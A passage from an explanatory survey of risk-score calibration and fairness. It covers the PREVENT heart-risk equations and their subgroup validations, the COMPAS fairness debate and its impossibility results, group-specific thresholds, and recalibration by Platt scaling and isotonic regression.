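The group-calibrated scores are 0.4 and 0.1 for men and 0.9 and 0.6 for women. With the same threshold, ten men would lose treatment and ten women would gain it, so the decision would change for 20 of the 100 people. The system would then treat 42 cases and eight non-cases, and the net benefit would rise from 0.30 to 0.34.

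The model can harm both groups and still look useful overall because its scores are partly a proxy for sex. The outcome rate is 84% among women and 16% among men, and four-fifths of the people with high scores are women. At this threshold, deciding by sex alone would do better than using the model, since the group-calibrated scores lead to treating every woman and no man. The group-calibrated scores would be more useful at a threshold of 0.7, where they would separate the women at 0.9 from those at 0.6.

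### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

The best evidence on how such errors arise in practice comes from cardiovascular medicine. From 2013, American doctors estimated a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the *pooled cohort equations*, which included race as a predictor. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data behind the equations came from cohort studies of mostly Black and White participants.

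These equations overestimated risk by about 40% to 50%, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. At that rate, a 7.5% cutoff corresponded to an actual risk of 5.0% to 5.4%. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, found overestimation in every racial and ethnic group they examined. At least part of the error was therefore shared across groups, and changing the cutoff can correct that part.

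In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT, for people aged 30 to 79. It predicts atherosclerotic disease (mainly heart attacks and strokes), heart failure, and total cardiovascular disease, which combines the two. It leaves out race and offers the deprivation level of the patient's neighbourhood as an optional feature. By contrast, the British calculator QRISK has included neighbourhood deprivation since 2007, and QRISK2 added ethnicity in 2008, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*.

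According to *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026), three American guidelines now use PREVENT. All three apply thresholds to ten-year risk.

- The 2025 guideline on high blood pressure uses total cardiovascular risk, with a cutoff of 7.5%, to help decide which patients with mildly raised pressure should start drugs.
- The 2026 guideline on cholesterol uses the risk of atherosclerotic disease. The American Heart Association's summary says that it recommends drugs at 5% or more and calls them reasonable from 3% to just under 5%, after a discussion with the patient.
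- The 2026 guideline on cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome, a combination of heart, kidney and metabolic problems, uses a total risk of 7.5% as the threshold for certain newer drugs in some adults with type 2 diabetes. PREVENT also helps doctors decide whom to test for early disease, as the American Heart Association's *Use of Predicted Risk and Expected Benefit to Guide Decision-Making* (2026) explains.

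The cholesterol guideline lowered its cutoffs because the new scores are lower. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes 3% on PREVENT as roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the old equations. American doctors got a new cutoff with the new calculator, unlike the British doctors who kept the 20% threshold when they switched from Framingham to QRISK2.

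### What the validations measured

*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) covers 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, who were followed for up to ten years. It reports the ratio of predicted to observed risk. The table inverts these ratios, so a number above 1 means that PREVENT underestimated risk. The effective thresholds are for the basic version of PREVENT at a cutoff of 7.5%. They are only rough, because they assume that the ratio is the same at every score.

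| Group | People | Observed-to-expected ratio, basic version | Effective threshold | Observed-to-expected ratio, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 1.19 | 8.9% | 1.59 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 1.16 | 8.7% | 1.35 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 1.04 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.94 | 7.1% | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.78 | 5.8% | 1.01 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.72 | 5.4% | 0.93 |

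Au and colleagues describe calibration in the Asian and Pacific Islander groups as good overall. But the differences are large for a clinic with a fixed cutoff, where a White member would need a true risk of about 8.9% to qualify for treatment and a Korean member only about 5.4%. The single category "Asian" also combines groups whose values range from 0.72 for Korean members to 0.96 for Southeast Asian members other than Vietnamese.

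The full version of PREVENT adds a measure of blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation. It brought the ratio for Asian members close to 1 but made the underestimate for White members much worse. The gap between the two groups grew, with the White ratio rising from 1.4 times the Asian ratio in the basic version to 1.5 times in the full one. A researcher who looked only at the Asian members would miss this and conclude that the extra features had fixed the problem.

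Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern among 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. They reported *calibration slopes*, which measure how many percentage points observed risk rises for each point of predicted risk. A slope above 1 indicates underestimation. The slope was 1.18 for White patients and 0.84 for Asian patients, almost the same as the Kaiser ratios, and 1.02 for Hispanic patients. The Sutter and Kaiser results agree less closely for smaller groups. Filipino patients had a slope of 0.77, although their Kaiser ratio was close to 1, so a correction from one health system may not suit another.

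The underestimate for Black patients varies widely between studies. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, in a study of 161,202 Kaiser members in their thirties. The observed-to-expected ratio for total cardiovascular disease was 1.85 for Black members (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). It was 1.04 for both White members and Asian and Pacific Islander members, and 0.93 for Hispanic members.

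PREVENT ranked Black members at least as well as members of other groups. Its C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.72 for Black members and between 0.68 and 0.72 for the other groups.

For atherosclerotic disease, the slope among these Black members was 1.84, so someone with a score of 3% has a true risk of about 5.5%. Under the cholesterol guideline, drugs are reasonable after a discussion at 3% but recommended at 5.5%. Few people in their thirties have scores that high, however. Only 1.4% of the Black members and 0.6% to 0.7% of the others had any cardiovascular event during the study.

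The same study shows why the choice of measure matters. At cutoffs of 3.5%, 5% and 7.5%, PREVENT found a larger share of future cases among Black members than in any other group. Judged by that error rate, it served them best, even though it underestimated their risk by almost half. (Whether error rates or calibration should decide what counts as fair is a separate dispute.)

At Sutter Health, by contrast, the slope for Black patients was 1.16, about the same as for White patients. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the slopes among American veterans as similar across racial and ethnic groups. But *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) gives the slopes from that study as 1.29 for Black veterans and 1.09 overall. At a cutoff of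 7.5%, those slopes would mean effective thresholds of about 9.7% for Black veterans and 8.2% overall. All of these studies found that PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, but their results differ on whether it underestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients.

There is less evidence on income. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT's five-year predictions on 406,230 patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. According to Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, PREVENT substantially underestimated risk for Black patients, people in the most deprived neighbourhoods and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hong and colleagues, quoted in AJMC (2026), advise health systems to check calibration in each subgroup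 before applying thresholds.

Two months earlier, some of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion in a conference abstract, *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). They called PREVENT fair across demographic and social groups and found little benefit from recalibrating it. The conclusions may differ partly because the abstract covered atherosclerotic disease over ten years, while the Duke study covered all cardiovascular disease over five.

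In the largest validation, *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*, Neuen, Major and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 6.4 million people and found generally good calibration across regions. But they did not report calibration by race, insurance or deprivation, as Harris and colleagues point out in their paper on the coverage gap, so the study can't show whether PREVENT is miscalibrated between those groups. PREVENT could be well calibrated in a region overall and still make large errors, if it overestimates risk in some groups and underestimates it in others.

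Even the regional result may not hold everywhere. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a test in four American health systems, where PREVENT predicted average risks of 5% to 6%. The model underestimated the observed rate at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt. Hospitals in those three systems that used the official threshold would in effect apply a higher one, even without differences between groups.

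A change in who is eligible for treatment does not alone show that a score is miscalibrated. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that switching from the old equations to PREVENT lowered risk estimates by the largest proportion for Black patients. The gap was wider at lower treatment thresholds, and adding neighbourhood deprivation only partly narrowed it. But the old equations overestimated risk, so the larger fall could be a larger correction, and only outcomes can show whether the new estimates are too low.

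### Why the errors might differ between groups

The validations measure the gaps much better than they explain them. The most obvious possible explanation is missing features, as with the clinic's smokers. PREVENT gives the same score to two people with the same blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements, so if one group faces hardships that raise its risk beyond what those measurements reflect, the score will be too low for that group.

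Including neighbourhood deprivation was meant to capture some of this, but it barely changed the ratio for Kaiser's young Black members, which fell from 1.85 to 1.82. Gauen and colleagues suggest that a neighbourhood average gives too little information about each resident, and they cite a study in which using details of individuals' circumstances modestly improved calibration for Black and White participants. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy report that adding race and social circumstances made no material difference at Duke. This is evidence against missing social information as the main cause there.

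A score can be calibrated for two groups even if their base rates, or overall outcome rates, differ. The clinic's smokers have three times the heart attack rate of its non-smokers, but the full table is calibrated for both because it includes smoking. Miscalibration arises when the features explain only part of the difference. In Hoessly's example, the average score is 0.68 for women and 0.32 for men, while their true rates are 0.84 and 0.16. Both averages are closer to the overall rate of 0.50 than the true rates are, so the score is too low for women, the group at higher risk, and too high for men.

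Groups may also differ in how much data they are missing. PREVENT requires cholesterol and kidney tests, and patients with poor access to care are less likely to have had them. At Duke, only 31% of patients had complete records. For the others, Hong and colleagues filled each gap with the median for patients of the same race and sex. PREVENT underestimated risk more when the analysis included these patients. If people who miss their tests tend to be less healthy, filling the gaps with medians will make their scores too low.

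This could explain some of the gap at Duke, but not the one among Kaiser's young members, since Gauen and colleagues excluded everyone with incomplete records. They excluded about three-quarters of members aged 20 to 39 for missing or out-of-range values, so the rest may not be typical. In Au and colleagues' table, fewer Asian members than White members lacked the blood sugar test (70% versus 76%) and the urine test (78% versus 82%). This contradicts their suggestion that the full version affected the groups differently because Asian members had more missing tests.

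Outcomes can also be missing from the data. Harris and colleagues note in their paper on the coverage gap that more than 90% of the data used to build PREVENT came from a single database of bills and health records, which may miss some heart attacks and strokes, particularly among disadvantaged patients. A model trained on those records predicts recorded illness, so its scores will be too low for people whose illnesses often go unrecorded.

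Researchers fitted the same PREVENT equations to everyone, so the largest group had the most influence on the result. This is a more likely cause of the miscalibration than small samples. Asian people made up only 3% of the participants in the study that developed PREVENT, but that was still 83,602 people. Small numbers matter more when researchers test a model. Yan and colleagues had 861 Puerto Rican patients, and the confidence interval for these patients' slope ran from 0.54 to 1.36, so PREVENT could be seriously wrong for them in either direction.

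Harris, Bilker and Hennessy propose another cause of miscalibration. PREVENT estimates the chance of a cardiovascular event before death from something else, and it combines all other causes of death into one category. The death rate for this category is a weighted sum of the rates for cancer, overdose, injury and other causes, with weights that reflect the population used to build the model. In a population with a different mix of causes, the model may overestimate or underestimate these deaths at a given age and level of risk. If it overestimates them, it will predict too few cardiovascular events, because it predicts that too many people will die before having one.

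They predict that PREVENT will underestimate risk in groups with many deaths from overdose, suicide and injury, but they haven't tested this, and it isn't obvious that the error would go in that direction. Extra deaths that the model didn't expect would leave fewer people alive to have a heart attack, so its predictions would be too high. The effect must also be small in young people, as they acknowledge. If 2% of a group die of other causes over ten years, at a steady rate, those deaths prevent only about 1% of its heart attacks. A mistake about so few deaths couldn't make the true risk of Black members in their thirties almost twice the predicted risk.

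Their argument about measurement is stronger. Many validations, including those at Duke and Kaiser, estimate observed risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats people who die of something else as if they had left the study and could still have a heart attack later. This makes the observed rate too high. If 30% of a group of older patients die of other causes within ten years, again at a steady rate, the estimate will be almost a fifth too high. A perfectly calibrated model would appear to underestimate their risk, and the apparent error would be largest in the groups with the most deaths from other causes.

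## Is one threshold on calibrated scores fair to every group?

If a model's scores are calibrated in every group, a single threshold applies the same risk cutoff to everyone. But it can select a much larger share of one group than of another, and its decisions can be wrong more often for one group.

People have argued over whether this is unfair since 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the dispute. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated. Because COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, this meant only that Black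 and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Among defendants who scored seven, for example, 61% of Black and 60% of White defendants reoffended (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*).

### The case for a single threshold

In the pretrial setting the "treatment" is detention, and Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues let c stand for the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If d(X) is 1 for the defendants a rule detains and 0 for the rest, the rule's utility is

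E[ d(X)·(E[Y|X] − c) ].

By the earlier argument for thresholds, this is largest when the rule detains exactly the defendants whose risk is at least c. The rule doesn't use group membership, so two people with the same risk get the same decision.

A legislature might instead require equal detention rates in every group, or equal *false positive rates*, meaning that the court detains the same share of each group's non-cases. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that the best rule under either requirement sets a separate threshold for each group. Unless those thresholds are equal, the court must release some people who are riskier than others it detains.

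They estimated the loss using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own risk model without race as a feature and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. In the table, a low-risk detainee is someone who would have been released under the single threshold.

| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
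|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 39% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it detained 31% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants.

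These figures count arrests, which are an imperfect record of crimes. The calculation also assumes that detention is equally harmful for everyone. It ignores long-term effects, which is why Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues call their measure "immediate" utility.

The case for one threshold is stronger in medicine, where the person harmed by a wrong decision is usually the patient. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of diabetes screening, for which doctors have proposed a threshold of 1.5% risk. In American survey data, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans exceed that threshold. To screen 75% of each group, a health service would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. An Asian American with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, while a White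 American with a 1.2% risk would have an unnecessary one.

By the threshold formula, the service would be treating one found case as worth 44 unnecessary tests for Asian patients and 99 for White patients. The original threshold implies 66 for both. Nobody has suggested that early diagnosis is worth less to Asian patients, so the change would harm people in both groups without helping anyone.

### Why error rates differ

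An invented example shows how calibrated scores lead to unequal error rates. A hospital tests 600 older and 600 younger patients for a disease, and everyone gets a score of 0.6 or 0.2. Both scores are calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital treats everyone who scores 0.6.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 0.6 (cases among them) | 300 (180) | 150 (90) |
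| Patients scoring 0.2 (cases among them) | 300 (60) | 450 (90) |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Share of treated patients who are cases | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 120/360 = 33% | 60/420 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 60/240 = 25% | 90/180 = 50% |

Older patients without the disease are more than twice as likely as younger ones to be treated, and younger patients with the disease are twice as likely as older ones to go untreated.

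Chouldechova gives the identity that connects these numbers. If π is a group's base rate, PPV is the share of its selected members who are cases, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates, then

FPR = π/(1 − π) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high as the rate for White defendants.

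Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that involves no threshold. They consider three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

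The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the scores in that group add up to its number of cases. Let y be the average score of cases and x the average score of non-cases. For the hospital's patients,

older: 240y + 360x = 240, so x = (2/3)·(1 − y)

younger: 180y + 420x = 180, so x = (3/7)·(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even if the conditions hold only approximately, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. They don't recommend which condition to give up.

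Neither result quite proves that one threshold on calibrated scores must lead to unequal error rates. Chouldechova warns that calibrated scores can have different PPVs in different groups, in which case the error rates can match by chance. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold to 0.4 and has 640 younger patients, of whom 280 score 3/7 and 360 score 1/9. Their base rate is 25%. The hospital treats 120 of the 160 cases and 160 of the 480 non-cases, so it misses 25% of cases and treats 33% of non-cases, the same error rates as for older patients.

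Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of smoothly distributed risks, the best threshold rule leads to unequal false positive rates and selection rates across groups. This can happen even when base rates are equal, because two groups can have the same average risk but different shares of people at very high risk.

### The argument for equal error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes equalising error rates across groups. Under *equalized odds*, the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that applies only to people with the desirable outcome. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group.

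A perfectly accurate model always meets both conditions, but it doesn't select groups at equal rates when their base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues also argue that their conditions give decision makers an incentive to collect better data. A bank with poor data on one group can't meet the conditions by refusing most of that group's applicants. It must lend to riskier applicants in that group or turn away good ones in other groups, and either choice costs it money.

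Their method keeps the model and changes the thresholds for each group, sometimes with randomisation. Suppose the hospital wants equal false negative rates. With a threshold of 0.5, one unnecessary treatment cancels the benefit of treating one case. The hospital could lower the younger patients' rate to 25% by treating a random half of those who score 0.2. It would treat 45 more people with the disease and 180 more without it, a net loss of 135 units. Or it could raise the older patients' rate to 50% by treating only 200 of the 300 who score 0.6. This loses only 20 units, so optimisation would lead to this option. The false negative rates would then be equal because 60 sick older patients had lost their treatment, and no younger patient would be better off.

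Critics call this levelling down. They also object, more generally, that error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Suppose 420 healthy younger people with a score of zero join the hospital's list. The false positive rate for younger patients falls from 14% to 7%, although the hospital hasn't changed its decision about anyone. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A gap in error rates may come from a different standard at the threshold or only from a different distribution of risk, and we can't tell which from the error rates alone.

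Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give an example in which equal error rates would hurt a disadvantaged group. A hospital programme for patients with complex needs has room for 2% of about 50,000 patients, and a model predicts who will have high medical costs. Enrolling the patients with the highest scores brings in 758 who do have high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled are Black. With equal false negative rates, the programme would enrol 747 high-cost patients and only 113 Black patients. Black patients in these data are more likely to have high costs, so the model misses a smaller share of them, and equalising the rates means raising their threshold. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern is reversed, and equal error rates would bring in more Black patients. (High cost is itself a doubtful measure of need.)

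The objection matters outside research because legislators have tried to act on it. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass.

This is a good reason not to set thresholds by equalising error rates, but unequal rates can still be a burden. In Broward County, a Black defendant who would have committed no violent crime was more than twice as likely as a White one to face detention. Such a defendant would find little comfort in knowing that the court treated everyone with the same score alike. Better information could help by separating more of these defendants from those who would reoffend, and Hardt and colleagues wanted to encourage that. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) is the only one of these works to examine how infra-marginality affects whether people see a system as fair.

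### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A designer can keep the score calibrated and still change who passes the threshold by leaving out features that would distinguish between members of a group.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each neighbourhood, Black and White applicants repay at the same rate, but Black applicants are more likely to live in neighbourhoods with lower repayment rates. The bank scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores everything else it knows about them.

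Suppose the bank lends when the chance of repayment is at least 80% (all numbers here are invented). Applicants with a steady income repay 90% of the time and others 60%, whatever their race. In Riverside, 60% of applicants of each race have a steady income, so the average repayment rate is 78%. In Hillside, 90% of applicants of each race have a steady income, so the average is 87%. Riverside has 800 Black and 200 White applicants, and Hillside has 100 Black and 900 White applicants.

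| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 1,100 |
| Approved using income | 570 (63%) | 930 (85%) |
| Approved using neighbourhood only | 100 (11%) | 900 (82%) |
| Applicants with a steady income whom the neighbourhood score rejects | 480 | 120 |

The neighbourhood score is perfectly calibrated for both races. Riverside applicants score 0.78, and 78% of them repay, whether they are Black or White. But 600 people with a 90% chance of repaying score just below the threshold, and four-fifths of them are Black.

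The bank earns less by using neighbourhood instead of income. At a threshold of 0.80, a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit, the bank makes 750 units using income and 350 using neighbourhood. Economists call giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group *taste-based discrimination*. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

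Leaving out information can also favour a group. In an example from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 20% of Black and 20% of White defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. The designer of the scores sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every White defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but if the three categories hold 40%, 40% and 20% of Black defendants, the court detains one Black defendant in five and no White defendants.

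In both examples, people who should be above the threshold fall below it because they get an average score. If the average is above the threshold, people who should be below it end up above it. This happens in the diabetes data when the model learns from badly measured ages and weights for Asian patients, an error that could easily come from carelessness. The share of these patients above the 1.5% threshold rises from 81% to 97%, so more have unnecessary tests, yet the scores remain calibrated.

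Scores and outcomes alone can't show whether a designer hid information or never had it. A gap in error rates is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. When the bank uses only neighbourhood, it approves 12% of the Black applicants who would repay and 83% of the White ones. The rates are also unequal when it uses income, at 72% and 89%.

A better test is to obtain the missing features and see whether they improve the predictions. An auditor with income records would find that Riverside applicants with steady incomes score 0.78 but repay 90% of the time, so the score is not calibrated by income even though it is calibrated by race. Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping groups, would rule this out if those groups included people with steady incomes. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues retrained a model on the Broward County data and got an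 AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, so COMPAS had not used all the available information. They found no evidence that anyone had left information out on purpose.

### When thresholds should differ

The argument for one threshold assumes that the gain G from treating a case and the loss L from treating a non-case are the same for everyone. If they differ between groups, the same argument leads to different thresholds. The heart attack clinic's threshold of 0.20 is the harm of the side effects (0.05) divided by the share of heart attacks the drug prevents (0.25). If the side effects were twice as bad for patients over 75, their threshold would be 0.40. If the drug prevented half of heart attacks in some group, that group's threshold would be 0.10.

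*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, gives the example of a defendant who is a single parent. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the threshold is 50%. If detaining a single parent does 1.4 times as much harm because it also affects the children, the threshold for single parents should be 70%.

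To compare how much a model helps different groups, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt net benefit. Ordinary net benefit is zero for every group if nobody gets treatment, even when one group has far more disease than another. Their *subgroup net benefit* includes the disease itself:

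sNB = 1 − π + λ·[TP/n − (FP/n)·t/(1 − t)],

where π is the group's base rate and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in true cases. A value of 1 means the disease does the group no harm. Both λ and t can vary by group.

They tested models of five-year diabetes risk on 477,558 UK Biobank participants, with a 15% threshold for referral to a lifestyle programme. The table shows each subgroup's net benefit per 10,000 people.

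| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

A single threshold helped every group, especially the worst-off, and narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by 48 units (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Referring a random 5% of people narrowed that gap by 25 units, but it did so by making both groups worse off. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian participants and gave them 32 units less benefit than the model with it. Only 2.1% of participants were Asian, so the estimates for them are less precise.

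When a health service can treat everyone above the threshold, the best threshold for each group is also the best for the whole population. This is no longer true when the service can't treat them all. In a second test, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered lung cancer scans for people with a six-year risk of at least 1.5%, who made up just under 5% of participants. If the service could scan only 3% of participants, it would have to choose between the greatest total benefit and a lower threshold for people in the most deprived areas.

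Going from one end of that choice to the other changed the benefit for the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000 and the overall benefit by 0.8. If that group is exactly a fifth of the participants, everyone else loses about 2 per 10,000 so that it can gain 4.2. People would disagree about whether this is a good exchange, and calibration can't settle the question. Both tests used the same λ for every group, so they don't show that any group needs a different threshold because treatment works differently for it.

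Similar choices arise when a decision has several aims. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues imagine a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class but has places for only a quarter of its applicants. They prove that any policy that can't be improved on both counts at once has a threshold for each group, possibly a different one. A policy that equalises error rates both for students who would graduate and for those who wouldn't can usually be improved on both counts at once. The college does better to decide how much it values each aim and derive the thresholds from that.

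Even a well-justified group threshold may be illegal. American courts look closely at government decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. A hospital can sometimes avoid this problem by basing the threshold on the reason the groups differ instead of on group membership. If a drug is more dangerous for people with weak kidneys, and weak kidneys are more common in one group, the hospital can set a higher threshold for anyone with weak kidneys. This is also more accurate, because most groups include people with healthy kidneys who would benefit from the ordinary threshold.

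## How can scores be recalibrated, overall and for each group?

When a model ranks patients well but gives them the wrong scores, a clinic can often keep the model and correct its output. The clinic collects outcomes for patients who weren't in the training data, compares those outcomes with the scores, and fits a function that converts each old score to a new one. Recalibration methods differ mainly in which functions they allow. A method that allows only a few shapes of function needs little data, but it may not include one that fits.

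### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* can only stretch and shift the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = A · (old log-odds) + B.

Platt proposed this method in 1999 for classifiers whose raw outputs were not probabilities. Medical statisticians call essentially the same method *logistic recalibration*. The clinic finds A and B by running a logistic regression, which gives the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on the observed outcomes.

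If the heart attack clinic has outcomes for all 1,000 patients, the best fit for its doubled scores of 0.08, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.92 is A = 0.58 and B = −1.34. A score of 0.44 has log-odds of −0.24. Recalibration changes the log-odds to 0.58 × (−0.24) − 1.34 = −1.48, which gives a new score of about 0.19.

*Isotonic regression* requires only that the new score never fall as the old one rises. Among all such maps, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. To find it, the clinic sorts its patients by score and calculates the outcome rate at each score. If a score has a lower rate than the one before it, the clinic pools the patients at both scores and uses their combined rate, repeating this until no rate falls as the score rises. Here the rates already rise, so each score becomes the outcome rate at that score.

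| Patients | Doubled score | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, normal blood pressure | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Non-smoker, high blood pressure | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Smoker, normal blood pressure | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Smoker, high blood pressure | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The right correction is to halve every score, which Platt scaling cannot do with any choice of A and B. It predicts the right total of 160 heart attacks, but it gives smokers with normal blood pressure scores just below the threshold of 0.20. The clinic would then treat 100 patients and gain 130 units of utility, compared with 120 using the doubled scores and the full 150 using isotonic regression.

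Isotonic regression is more likely to fit chance variation in a small sample. Suppose the clinic has outcomes for only 100 patients, with 2 heart attacks among 40 in the first row, 6 among 30 in the second, 3 among 20 in the third and 5 among 10 in the last. The rate falls from 20% in the second row to 15% in the third, so the clinic merges them into one block with a rate of 9/50, or 18%. It would now leave out the smokers with normal blood pressure because, by chance, there were one or two fewer heart attacks. With continuous scores, the problem is worst at the ends of the scale. If the patient with the highest score happens to have a heart attack, isotonic regression gives that patient a score of 100%.

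With enough data, isotonic regression has a better guarantee than Platt scaling. Rossellini and colleagues prove that it brings the cutoff calibration error (the largest gap over any range of scores) towards zero as the sample grows, whatever the original model. The proven limit is again loose, at about 35/√n with 95% confidence, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes about 500,000 patients. They also give an example with four scores that Platt scaling leaves miscalibrated even with infinite data. The same happens in the clinic, where Platt scaling cuts the cutoff error from 0.16 to 0.014 but more patients would not reduce it further. Rossellini and colleagues propose a modified Platt scaling that has the same guarantee as isotonic regression.

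If A is positive, neither method can reverse the order of two patients, so a clinic satisfied with a model's ranking risks little by using them.

### Aiming at the threshold

A clinic that uses one threshold needs its recalibrated score to be accurate only at that threshold. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove that if the outcome rate rises with the score, a recalibrated score has the highest possible net benefit exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold.

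In the clinic, A = 0.75 and B = −1.08 would turn the doubled scores into 0.05, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.68. The two middle scores are now right, so the decisions at a threshold of 0.20 are right too. But smokers with high blood pressure get a score of 0.68 when their true rate is 0.46. Anyone who later used these scores with a threshold of 0.60 would wrongly treat those patients.

Mishra and colleagues offer two ways to find such a map from data. One is a logistic regression that gives more weight to patients whose outcome rate is near the threshold. The other considers only values of A and B that bring the net benefit within one standard error of the highest achievable, and picks the best-fitting pair among them. To see whether either method is worth using, a researcher can plot the net benefit of the original scores at every possible cutoff. The peak of the curve is the highest net benefit that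 any order-preserving recalibration could achieve.

*Standardized net benefit* is net benefit divided by the outcome rate, so a perfect model gets 1. In one simulation, the original scores were too low near a threshold of 0.30 and too high elsewhere. With 5,000 patients to learn from, ordinary logistic recalibration raised the standardized net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455, and the two new methods raised it to about 0.50. With 500 patients, the weighted method did no better than the ordinary one.

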